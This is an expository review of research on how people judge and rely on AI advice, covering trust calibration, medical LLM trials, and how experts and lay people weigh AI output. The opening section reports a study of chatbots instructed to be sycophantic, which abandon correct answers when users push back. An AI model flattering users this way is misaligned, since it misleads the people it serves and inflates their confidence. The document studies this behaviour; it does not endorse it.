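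Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared people's ratings of a chatbot with how well it resisted pressure to accept wrong answers. They gave the same LLM four sets of instructions. One told it to put accuracy before agreement, two made it mildly or strongly sycophantic, and one left its usual behaviour unchanged. All four versions answered 53% to 54% of ordinary knowledge questions correctly. The researchers then tested them on other questions, with a simulated user repeatedly arguing for a wrong answer.

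| Version | Right after the user pushed back |
|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% |
| Usual behaviour | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

Two hundred people then each talked with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics. They rated the accuracy-first version lowest for respect and satisfaction. They also trusted it less than the usual version (3.73 versus 4.26 out of 5). Making the chatbot more sycophantic than usual didn't raise its ratings, perhaps because the usual version was already quite agreeable.

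The policy questions had no agreed right answer, so these participants weren't choosing false answers over true ones. The instructions changed the chatbot's manner as well as how often it agreed, so people may have disliked how it disagreed rather than the fact that it disagreed. In a separate study, 198 people used the four versions for feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of the final emails didn't clearly differ between versions. Sycophancy may do less damage on easy tasks like this than on questions where the user is badly mistaken.

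### Is agreement a good sign?

People have a good reason to feel surer when an adviser agrees with them, provided that the adviser reached its answer independently. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the user is right 70% of the time and the adviser 80%, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right in 56% of cases and both wrong in 6%. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

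0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06) ≈ 0.90

But if the adviser just repeats the user's view, its agreement adds no information, and the chance that the user is right stays at 70%. A user who treats that agreement as a second opinion will be 90% confident when they should be 70%. The adviser is more likely to repeat a user's view if the user states it before asking the question. Arguing with a chatbot is also a poor way to test its answer. In Naveed and Fain's study, the usual version of the chatbot ended up wrong on about 40% of questions when the user kept insisting on a wrong answer.

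People don't always prefer advisers who recommend what they already favour. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people to choose among three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. The researchers had measured each person's values with a questionnaire. One adviser recommended the option that fit the person's values and gave reasons that matched those values. Another recommended the same option for different reasons. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the other option, for example by telling a devoted parent to take the promotion because the extra money would help them care for their children.

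This third adviser was the most popular, with 40% of choices. Advisers may therefore win more trust by sharing someone's values than by sharing their conclusion. But the researchers inferred participants' favoured option from the questionnaire instead of asking them what they would do, so some people may have agreed with the supposedly opposite advice. The preference also weakened when participants chose advisers for new tasks. 38% wanted none of the three when the adviser would act on their behalf, compared with 12% when it would only give advice.

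Either way, people were responding to how well an adviser's reasoning suited them, and a persuasive argument based on a person's own values can support a bad decision as easily as a good one.

### Accuracy lost in conversation

So far the user has had to judge a finished answer. In practice they also have to describe the problem, and accuracy can be lost before they get an answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, named the conditions that might be responsible and chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches.

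When researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they were worse at naming a condition, with the control group's odds of naming one 1.76 times as high.

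During the conversations, the models' replies included a relevant condition in only about 69% of cases, compared with 95% when the models were given the whole scenario. Participants then left many of those conditions out of their final answers. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so their choices were little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

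Part of the apparent loss may come from the scoring, which favoured longer lists by giving credit if any listed condition was relevant. List length can't explain why the models chose the right level of care more often on their own, since that question allowed only one answer. It also can't explain why people with an LLM did worse than the control group, unless the control group listed more conditions.

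The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's opening message left out important information, and only seven of those users later mentioned further symptoms. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. One participant explained their decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back some information and used it to test the model's suggestions, which is a better check than judging how confident the model sounds.

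Accepting every answer wouldn't have solved this problem. The 900 right answers in the worked example have to be to questions as the user asks them, and a model can score much higher on complete, well-written cases. Bean and colleagues also had an LLM play the patient, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. A company that tested its chatbot only on simulated users would have overestimated how much it helped.

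The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking about symptoms that a user hasn't mentioned. Higher exam scores alone would be weak evidence of that, because in several scenarios a model answered more than 80% of related medical exam questions correctly, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right.

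## Do people learn how reliable an adviser is?

People who can't tell which of a chatbot's answers are wrong could still learn from experience how often it is wrong, and adjust how much they rely on it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone drops a rock from a canoe into the pool (the level falls). The researchers chose hard questions, and students who tried them beforehand got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

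Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned. It argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth it always argued against the participant's original answer, so the share of people who switched shows how much its record affected their reliance. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation (ground-truth feedback).

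In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about, and the adviser was right about half the time. In the third, the fifth question was one the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, so everyone the adviser persuaded changed a right answer to a wrong one.

| Fifth question | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Half right | Never right |
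|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Yes | 95% switched | 80% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant sure and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Participant sure and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |

People relied more on the adviser with the better record only when they got feedback. The 10-point difference in the last row could easily be chance, because its margin of error is roughly 20 points either way, but the true difference is very unlikely to be as large as the 46 points in the row above and in the usual direction. The third experiment is the best test because it assigned feedback at random, whereas the first two ran at different times. It also separates feedback from payment, which Shaw and Nave had combined.

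Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line message naming an answer, instead of having a conversation with the adviser. Among those given feedback, 25% followed the adviser that had always been right and 6% followed the one that had never been right. Without feedback, 19% and 16% did. People learned from the adviser's record in much the same way whether or not it could argue for its answer, but they followed it far more often when it could.

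### Were people wrong to follow it?

An adviser with a perfect record talked 67% of people out of a correct answer, which sounds alarming. But following it was reasonable. A standard way to estimate accuracy from a short record is

estimated accuracy = (right answers + 1) / (answers seen + 2)

After four right answers out of four, this gives the adviser a 5/6 chance of being right, or about 83%. The same participants had just learned that two of their own four confident answers were wrong, which gives them a 50% chance. Someone in that position should switch to the adviser's answer. Those who switched ended up wrong because the researchers had arranged for the adviser to be wrong on that question.

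Of the participants who had seen the adviser fail four times in a row, 61% still followed it, which is harder to defend. Its estimated accuracy was 1/6, so with only two options they should have picked the opposite of its recommendation. Jones and colleagues calculate that people this unsure would have switched about 40% of the time by chance. Participants in this group rated the adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so many took its advice despite knowing it was poor. They were about as likely to think it had made honest mistakes as to think someone had told it to mislead them.

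### Trust that starts high

People relied heavily on advisers before they had any evidence about them. In the fourth experiment, 83% of those who disagreed with an LLM on the first question adopted its answer. In the first experiment, feedback reduced reliance on the flawed advisers. Among people who disagreed with the adviser that was right half the time, the share who adopted its answer fell from 77% on the first question to 54% on the fourth. For the adviser that was never right, the share fell from 56% to 35%. In the second experiment, where nobody got feedback, reliance did not clearly change.

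Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in LLMs and lose it rather than gain it. High initial trust is well supported, but their own results suggest that trust can also grow. In the third experiment, 44% of people without feedback adopted the wrong answer. Feedback showing a perfect record raised this to 67%, and feedback showing a very poor one lowered it to 21%, a change of about the same size. However, the feedback also showed people how often they themselves were wrong, which may have made them more willing to take anyone's advice.

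People without feedback did notice some errors. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, the LLM persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for a right answer and 48% when it argued for a wrong one. Yet they relied on the adviser that was never right just as much afterwards. The researchers suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Their caution was reasonable, because 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

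### Judging an adviser by agreement

Without feedback, people can still judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. On 20 cases that people tend to feel sure about, a statistical model's predictions matched most people's 40%, 70% or 100% of the time. The more the model agreed with participants, the more they relied on it later. In another experiment, once participants saw the model's overall accuracy, their reliance depended mostly on that accuracy rather than on agreement.

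How well this works depends on how good people's own answers are. Suppose a question has two options, the person is right with probability u and the adviser with probability a, and their errors are unrelated. Then

agreement rate = ua + (1 − u)(1 − a)

A person who is right 95% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate adviser on 86% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 59%, which is a clear difference. A person who is right 55% of the time, like the confident participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, will agree with the same advisers on 54% and 51%, and would need thousands of questions to notice the difference. Lu and Yin warn that people who judge by agreement may rely too much on systems that share their biases.

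Jones and colleagues also had every adviser agree with the participant on exactly two of the first four questions, so participants couldn't use agreement to judge reliability. They had expected some learning without feedback because two earlier studies of human advisers had found it. In one of those studies, participants estimated the dates of historical events, and a wildly wrong date can reveal that an adviser is unreliable. The finding that people don't learn without feedback may therefore be too pessimistic for someone who asks a chatbot about their own field, but it probably holds when people ask a question because they don't know the answer.

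### Do people learn faster about LLMs than about people?

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other online participants. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. Across all five conversations, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time. These figures include questions on which the adviser and the participant agreed from the start. On the last question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and a good record clearly made the advice more persuasive only when it came from GPT-5.

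| Adviser | Always right before | Half right before |
|---|---|---|
| LLM | 90% switched | 55% |
| Human | 51% | 45% |

The LLM lost 35 points when it made errors and the human lost only six, which fits the earlier finding that people judge machines' mistakes more harshly. But the LLM that was right half the time still persuaded about as many people as the human who was always right.

The human advisers weren't experts, and the researchers assigned them a side to argue regardless of what they believed. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the LLM. One human adviser explained that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". People may give little credit to an adviser who is right for a bad reason. A doctor or lawyer can usually explain a correct answer, so this experiment doesn't show that a good record would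 raise trust in an expert less than trust in an LLM.

The instructions called both kinds of adviser "an advisor", so labelling can't explain the difference. Still, 94% of people who talked to the LLM recognised it as an AI and only nine thought it was human, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of that belief from that of the LLM's arguments.

### Stated and observed accuracy

People may also learn about an adviser from a published accuracy figure. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, gave 1,994 people the speed-dating task with advice from a model. They told some participants that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and gave others no accuracy figure. Everyone saw the same predictions.

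People followed the model more often if they had been told it was 90% or 95% accurate. Those told nothing about its accuracy behaved much like those told 60% or 70%. Halfway through the 40 predictions, a screen showed participants their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80%. Stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before that screen, and about 1.4% after it. Paying people for correct predictions made no clear difference.

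In another of their experiments, 1,042 people saw the model get 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 predictions right and then received identical advice on the next 20. Those who had seen it do better followed it more, whether they had heard it was 50% or 90% accurate. People also seemed to compare its record with their own and rely on it more if it had been more accurate than they were, which is sensible.

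It isn't always wise to replace the stated accuracy with the observed accuracy. A model that is 80% accurate will get between 13 and 19 of 20 predictions right about 95% of the time. A figure based on a large test is more precise, but if the test cases don't resemble the user's own, even a short record from real use may be a better guide.

### From one task to another

A single accuracy figure can describe a model that only predicts speed-dating outcomes. But chatbots answer questions on almost everything, so users have to use the answers they can check to infer how well a chatbot will do on the rest.

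*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses 18,972 examples, covering 79 kinds of task, to study how people judge an LLM's reliability from its answers. Participants estimated how likely an LLM was to answer one question correctly, saw how it answered another, and could then revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, they kept their original estimate. They changed it more often after seeing a wrong answer than a right one. A statistical model fitted to the responses predicts a change in 46% of cases after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

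These inferences fail when an AI is strong on hard tasks and weak on easier ones. Vafa and colleagues imagine one LLM that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. The second can do more, but someone who sees it solve an advanced problem may trust it with all three kinds. If they use it equally for each, a third of its answers will be wrong. Someone who uses the first LLM only for arithmetic will get no wrong answers.

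The researchers also simulated users who acted on an LLM's answer only if they were at least 99% confident in it. GPT-4 scored lowest of eight models because these users overestimated what it could do, but the scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. A gap that small, from a simulation with older models, is weak evidence that more capable systems mislead people more.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest in *Human Learning about AI* that people make such mistakes because they expect AI to struggle with whatever people find hard. In their experiment, 117 participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a maths problem to a person or an AI, and learned after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems.

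When the AI had a name and a chatbot's manner, 34% of participants still ended up giving it both kinds of problem, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". So sixty rounds of feedback weren't enough for everyone, and a humanlike presentation made learning harder. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expect an AI that is good at one task to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

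The same assumption can make people give up on a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents some useless answers from a parenting chatbot that was usually accurate. In one of their illustrations, a parent asks which car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat would be an understandable mistake, while advice on baby food would seem bizarre. After seeing understandable mistakes, 49% of the parents chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% after seeing bizarre ones.

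Not every experiment finds that failures on easy tasks put people off an AI more than failures on hard ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 people saw an AI tool fail on one, three or five of ten diagrams. The failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents each time it succeeded. Average bids were 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, which may have made the pattern of failures easy to see. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI that fails in unusual ways if they can tell when it will fail.

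Participants bid less for the tool when it had made more errors, but their bids fell less than they should have. If the tool worked as often on the new diagrams as on the old ones, a chance to use it was worth 45 cents after one error, 35 after three and 25 after five. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, so they fell by 6 cents while the value fell by 20. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have expected to do it badly.

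### Where can trust settle at the right level?

An adviser that is always wrong is easy to detect with feedback. Real advisers differ less, so people need more feedback to tell them apart. Suppose an adviser's true accuracy is p and someone wants to rule out a lower accuracy, q. The number of checked answers they need before the evidence favours p by 20 to 1 is roughly

n = ln(20) / [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

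A person needs to check about 8 answers to tell a 90% accurate adviser from one that is right half the time. Telling a 90% accurate adviser from an 80% accurate one takes about 80 answers, all on similar questions if accuracy varies by topic. Telling 99% from 98% takes almost 1,000.

Those figures apply only if people find out whether each answer was right, and often they see only what happened next. For example, a minor illness might clear up 95% of the time with the right advice and 90% of the time with the wrong advice. Patients would then recover in 94.5% of cases if their adviser was right 90% of the time, and in 92.5% if their adviser was right half the time. Almost all patients of either adviser would get better and credit the advice. Telling the two advisers apart from recoveries alone would take about 950 illnesses, compared with 8 answers checked for correctness.

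Lu and Yin mention college admissions and long-term investment as decisions where feedback comes late or never. Jones and colleagues add career and dietary advice, and political and personal questions that nobody ever settles. The table extends this reasoning to other decisions.

| Advice about | When the result arrives | What obscures it | Can experience bring trust close to accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
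| Tomorrow's weather | The next day | Little, over many days | Yes |
| Code | Within seconds of running it | Security flaws and rare bugs may stay hidden | Yes for whether it runs, no for whether it is secure |
| Diagnosis | Days to years | Many illnesses pass anyway | Only where a test confirms the answer |
| Law | Months to years | Many disputes settle, and outcomes depend on the other side | Rarely for a client, more often for a specialist |
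| Hiring and admissions | Years | Nobody sees how rejected applicants would have done | Hardly |
| Long-term investment | Years | Luck and the wider market | Hardly |
| Public policy | Years | Many other causes, and no second country to compare | Hardly |

Even where feedback is quick, it corrects too much trust more reliably than too little. People who trust a chatbot too much keep using it and see its mistakes, while those who trust it too little stop asking and never find out how often it would have been right. Reliance on LLMs seems to start high, so most people who use one for code or weather should reduce their reliance to roughly the right level. In diagnosis, law and policy, where feedback is slower, people's reliance will probably stay near where it started. That level may turn out to be right if AI becomes accurate enough in those fields, but people won't have learned it from experience.

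## Do experts judge AI advice better than lay people?

Task expertise is skill at the decision itself, such as reading a chest X-ray. AI expertise is knowledge of how a system works and where it tends to fail. A person can have one without the other, like a radiologist who knows nothing about how software learns to read scans. Most research on experts and AI advice concerns task expertise, and most of the experts studied are doctors.

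Task expertise should help people notice wrong answers, but it also gives them less reason to take advice. By the best-weight formula, someone whose typical error is half the adviser's should give the advice a weight of only 0.2. An expert who takes less advice than a lay person isn't necessarily making a mistake, unless the AI is better at the task than the expert.

### Radiologists and wrong advice

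In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues asked 265 physicians to diagnose eight patients from chest X-rays. The group included 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, labelled as coming from an AI system or an experienced radiologist. Human experts had written all the advice, whatever its label, and each participant received wrong advice on two of the eight cases.

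| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on both cases with wrong advice | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Right on both cases with wrong advice | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice | 40 points | 38 points |

These figures imply that radiologists reached the right diagnosis about 50% of the time with wrong advice and 90% with right advice, compared with about 38% and 75% for the other physicians. Radiologists were more accurate with either kind of advice, but wrong advice lowered accuracy by about the same amount in both groups.

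Labeling the advice as coming from an AI or a human made no clear difference to anyone's diagnoses. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from an AI, but they were no less likely to follow it. They did notice more of the errors, rating wrong advice about 1.0 point lower than correct advice, compared with 0.4 among the other physicians.

The experiment had no group without advice, and nobody recorded a diagnosis before seeing the advice. Some physicians would have got the difficult cases wrong anyway, so the gap in diagnostic accuracy between right and wrong advice combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice.

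In a later experiment, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians only correct advice, sometimes with marks on the X-ray showing where the problem was (*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, 2023). The marks raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among physicians in internal and emergency medicine, which brought them level with the radiologists. The radiologists' gain of 3.4 points could be due to chance.

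Radiologists didn't rate AI advice lower this time. Physicians rated it only 0.03 points higher than human advice on a seven-point scale (p = 0.77), although the paper's abstract reports this as a higher rating. Because all the advice was correct, the experiment can't show whether the marks helped physicians judge the advice or only made them more willing to accept it.

### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

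In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists rated 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. They gave a first rating, then saw an AI's rating and could change their own. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate, and set the AI to be wrong on five of the 24 images.

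Dermatologists switched answers in only 10.0% of the 1,384 cases where they were wrong and the AI was right. They kept their original answer in 85.6% of the 569 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong.

These two rates give no sign that the dermatologists could tell right advice from wrong. They add up to 95.6%, and they would add up to 100% if the dermatologists had switched equally often whether the advice was right or wrong. The second rate alone doesn't show good judgement, because a dermatologist who ignored the AI completely would have held firm 100% of the time.

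The scoring probably makes the dermatologists look worse than they were. Any rating near the middle of the scale counted as wrong, so a small move towards wrong advice could make a right answer wrong, while a small move towards right advice often wasn't enough to correct a wrong answer. Measured by weight of advice, the dermatologists moved slightly further towards right advice than towards wrong advice, but both averages were about 0.1, far below the 0.39 in the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues.

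The paper's counts show how much accuracy this cost.

| Whose answer counts | Share right |
|---|---|
| Dermatologists alone | 63.9% |
| Dermatologists after seeing the AI's rating | 64.9% |
| The AI, every time | 79.2% |
| Whichever of the two was right | 89.8% |

The dermatologists kept 487 right answers by refusing to switch to the AI's wrong ones, but they also kept 1,245 wrong answers that the AI would have corrected. Their accuracy rose by one percentage point with the AI's advice. It would have risen by 15 points if they had always accepted that advice, and by 26 with perfect judgement about when to switch.

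The dermatologists knew the AI's accuracy but not their own. Someone who believes they are right 90% of the time has good reason to ignore an adviser who is right 80% of the time, so the dermatologists may have misjudged their own accuracy more than the AI's. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less, but they had little reason to do so on this task. Working alone, those with more than five years' experience were right 64.1% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the rest.

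Radiologists have also given AI advice too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (2026), a conference report, describes a study of 227 radiologists in which an AI outperformed 78% of them on one measure of accuracy and 90% on another. The radiologists did not improve on average when they were given the AI's assessments, because they relied on them too little.

### Physicians working with LLMs

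Unlike an image classifier, an LLM can give reasons for its verdict, which a physician can check. In the trial *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians with access to GPT-4 scored hardly better than those without it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with the physician's and commented on the differences. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on difficult kidney cases. *RareLens* (2026) reports results for a system for rare diseases. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians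 had access to an LLM that cited its sources.

The last column of the table shows how much of the distance between the physicians' score and the AI's the physicians covered when they had help:

share of gap closed = (with AI − alone) / (AI alone − alone)

| Task and AI | Physicians alone | With AI | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General diagnosis, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
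| General diagnosis, customised GPT-4, physician first | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| General diagnosis, customised GPT-4, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Kidney disease, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |
| Rare disease, complete case | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% | 45% |
| Dermatology questions, LLM with sources | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% | 71% |

The scores for the trial by Goh and colleagues come from Sánchez (2026), *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The 87.5% follows from the dermatology paper's counts of right and wrong answers.

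In every row, physicians did better with the AI than without it, and the AI alone scored highest. Chance could explain the gains in the trial by Goh and colleagues, as well as the remaining gap between assisted physicians and the AI in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

In the kidney trial, physicians lost far more accuracy by rejecting good suggestions than by accepting bad ones. GPT-5 was right in 178 cases where the physician's first answer was wrong, and physicians corrected their answers in 85 of them, just under half. Of the 69 first answers that were right, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 69 appear to include cases where GPT-5 was also right, so 68 out of 69 is not quite the rate at which physicians resisted wrong suggestions.

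Physicians also leave out parts of the advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked 101 US physicians to write treatment plans for cases that general practitioners had referred to specialists. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but physicians who used it averaged fewer than two rounds of messages and omitted many of its good suggestions. Adding all of its suggestions to their own plans would have produced higher scores than either the physicians or GPT-5.4 achieved. The physicians evidently knew things that the model's plans left out, and that knowledge would have been lost if the model's plans had replaced theirs.

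Everett and colleagues' design seems to have helped, since physicians improved much more with it than with ordinary GPT-4 on the same cases. But the AI's answers weren't always independent of the physician's. In a sample of cases where the physician answered first, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first.

All these studies used written cases or exam-style questions, which favours the AI because someone else had already examined the patient and decided what to write down. In a clinic, the doctor has to do that. Bean and colleagues found that LLMs do much worse when the user leaves out symptoms.

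### When the LLM is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

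Physicians scored 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% when some contained errors. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the average score on those cases was about 62%. The course therefore didn't fully protect physicians from bad advice. Every participant had taken it, so the trial can't show how much it helped. The trial also can't show whether physicians would have done better without AI.

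Chanda and colleagues found that physicians' decisions to adopt an LLM's answer depended heavily on whether they thought the sources it cited supported that answer. This cue was reasonable but sometimes misled them. Overall, the physicians switched to the LLM's answer in 64.3% of cases where they had been wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer in 64.6% of cases where they had been right and it was wrong.

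| | Switched when the LLM was right | Held firm when the LLM was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one source seemed to support the answer | 76.9% | 34.8% |
| No source seemed to support it | 34.0% | 92.0% |

Checking the sources was sensible, because the LLM was right on 92.9% of the questions where most physicians thought a source supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians abandoned a correct one in 15 of 23 cases. The sample is small, and the physicians may have judged the sources after changing their minds. Those who already believed the LLM's answer may have read the source more generously.

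People who are still learning a task can have trouble telling whether AI has helped them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* reports that using AI raised the accuracy of 65 out of 185 medical students and lowered that of 26. The weakest students gained most. Students whose accuracy changed in either direction reported more influence from the AI than those whose accuracy stayed the same, so they could not judge from how influenced they felt whether the AI had helped.

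### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

People and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people outperformed the AI, but fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI alone when the AI was better. Both patterns appeared in one set of experiments, cited by Vaccaro and colleagues, that kept the design and the AI's accuracy the same.

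| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves, which is the best argument that task expertise helps people judge advice. But their results could also arise without any difference in judgement, because the same scrutiny can improve a weak AI's results and worsen a strong one's. The type of participant made no significant difference across the 106 experiments they analysed. Being better than the particular AI seems to matter more than being a professional.

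Later research has mostly agreed. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and concluded that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that the two rarely complement each other fully, according to the abstract in a post on the HIFA health forum, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*. The physician trials with LLMs also fit, since the AI outperformed the physicians in all of them and the two together never scored higher than the AI alone.

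Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that this picture is too pessimistic. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found only 10 in which participants were told the right answers as they went along. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in those studies, but the evidence is tentative because none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the result.

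### Dividing the work in advance

In most of these experiments, a person sees every case and decides each time how far to trust the AI. Sweden's mammography trial instead used a rule to divide part of the work. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on this trial of 105,934 women, which compared AI-supported screening with the standard method of having two radiologists read every mammogram.

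According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read each mammogram that the AI scored from 1 to 9 for cancer risk, and two read each one with the top score of 10. Lund University, where part of the research team works, says the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

| Result, as given by Sánchez | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
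|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. This study is stronger evidence than any of the experiments with written cases, because the researchers followed real patients to see which cancers the screening had missed.

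Most of the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% came from finding more cancers at screening. The fall in cancers that appeared between screenings could be due to chance. Some of the additional cancers may have been too slow-growing to ever cause harm. The trial didn't measure this or whether fewer women died.

The trial doesn't contradict Vaccaro and colleagues, because it had no group in which the AI worked alone. It also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the rule, because a radiologist still judged every mammogram and could follow or ignore the AI's marks. But the rule determined how much attention each mammogram got, and this saved work without any sign that more cancers were missed.

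### Which way do experts and lay people err?

No experiment described here gave doctors and lay people the same AI advice on the same cases. The nearest thing to a comparison is three studies that used the same two measures, including the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues.

| Participants | What the AI showed them | Switched when the AI was right | Held firm when the AI was wrong | Total |
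|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people judging hotel reviews | A verdict | 29.6% | 71.9% | 101.5% |
| Dermatologists judging skin images | A rating | 10.0% | 85.6% | 95.6% |
| Dermatology physicians answering questions | An answer with sources | 64.3% | 64.6% | 128.9% |

Dermatologists who saw only a rating were no better than lay people at telling right advice from wrong, though the scoring put them at a disadvantage. Physicians who could read the LLM's sources were much better at this, perhaps mainly because they could apply their expertise to those sources. Some of their skill may also have been in recognising when they were unsure of their own answer. That would lead them to switch more often when they were wrong, even if they couldn't judge the AI's answer.

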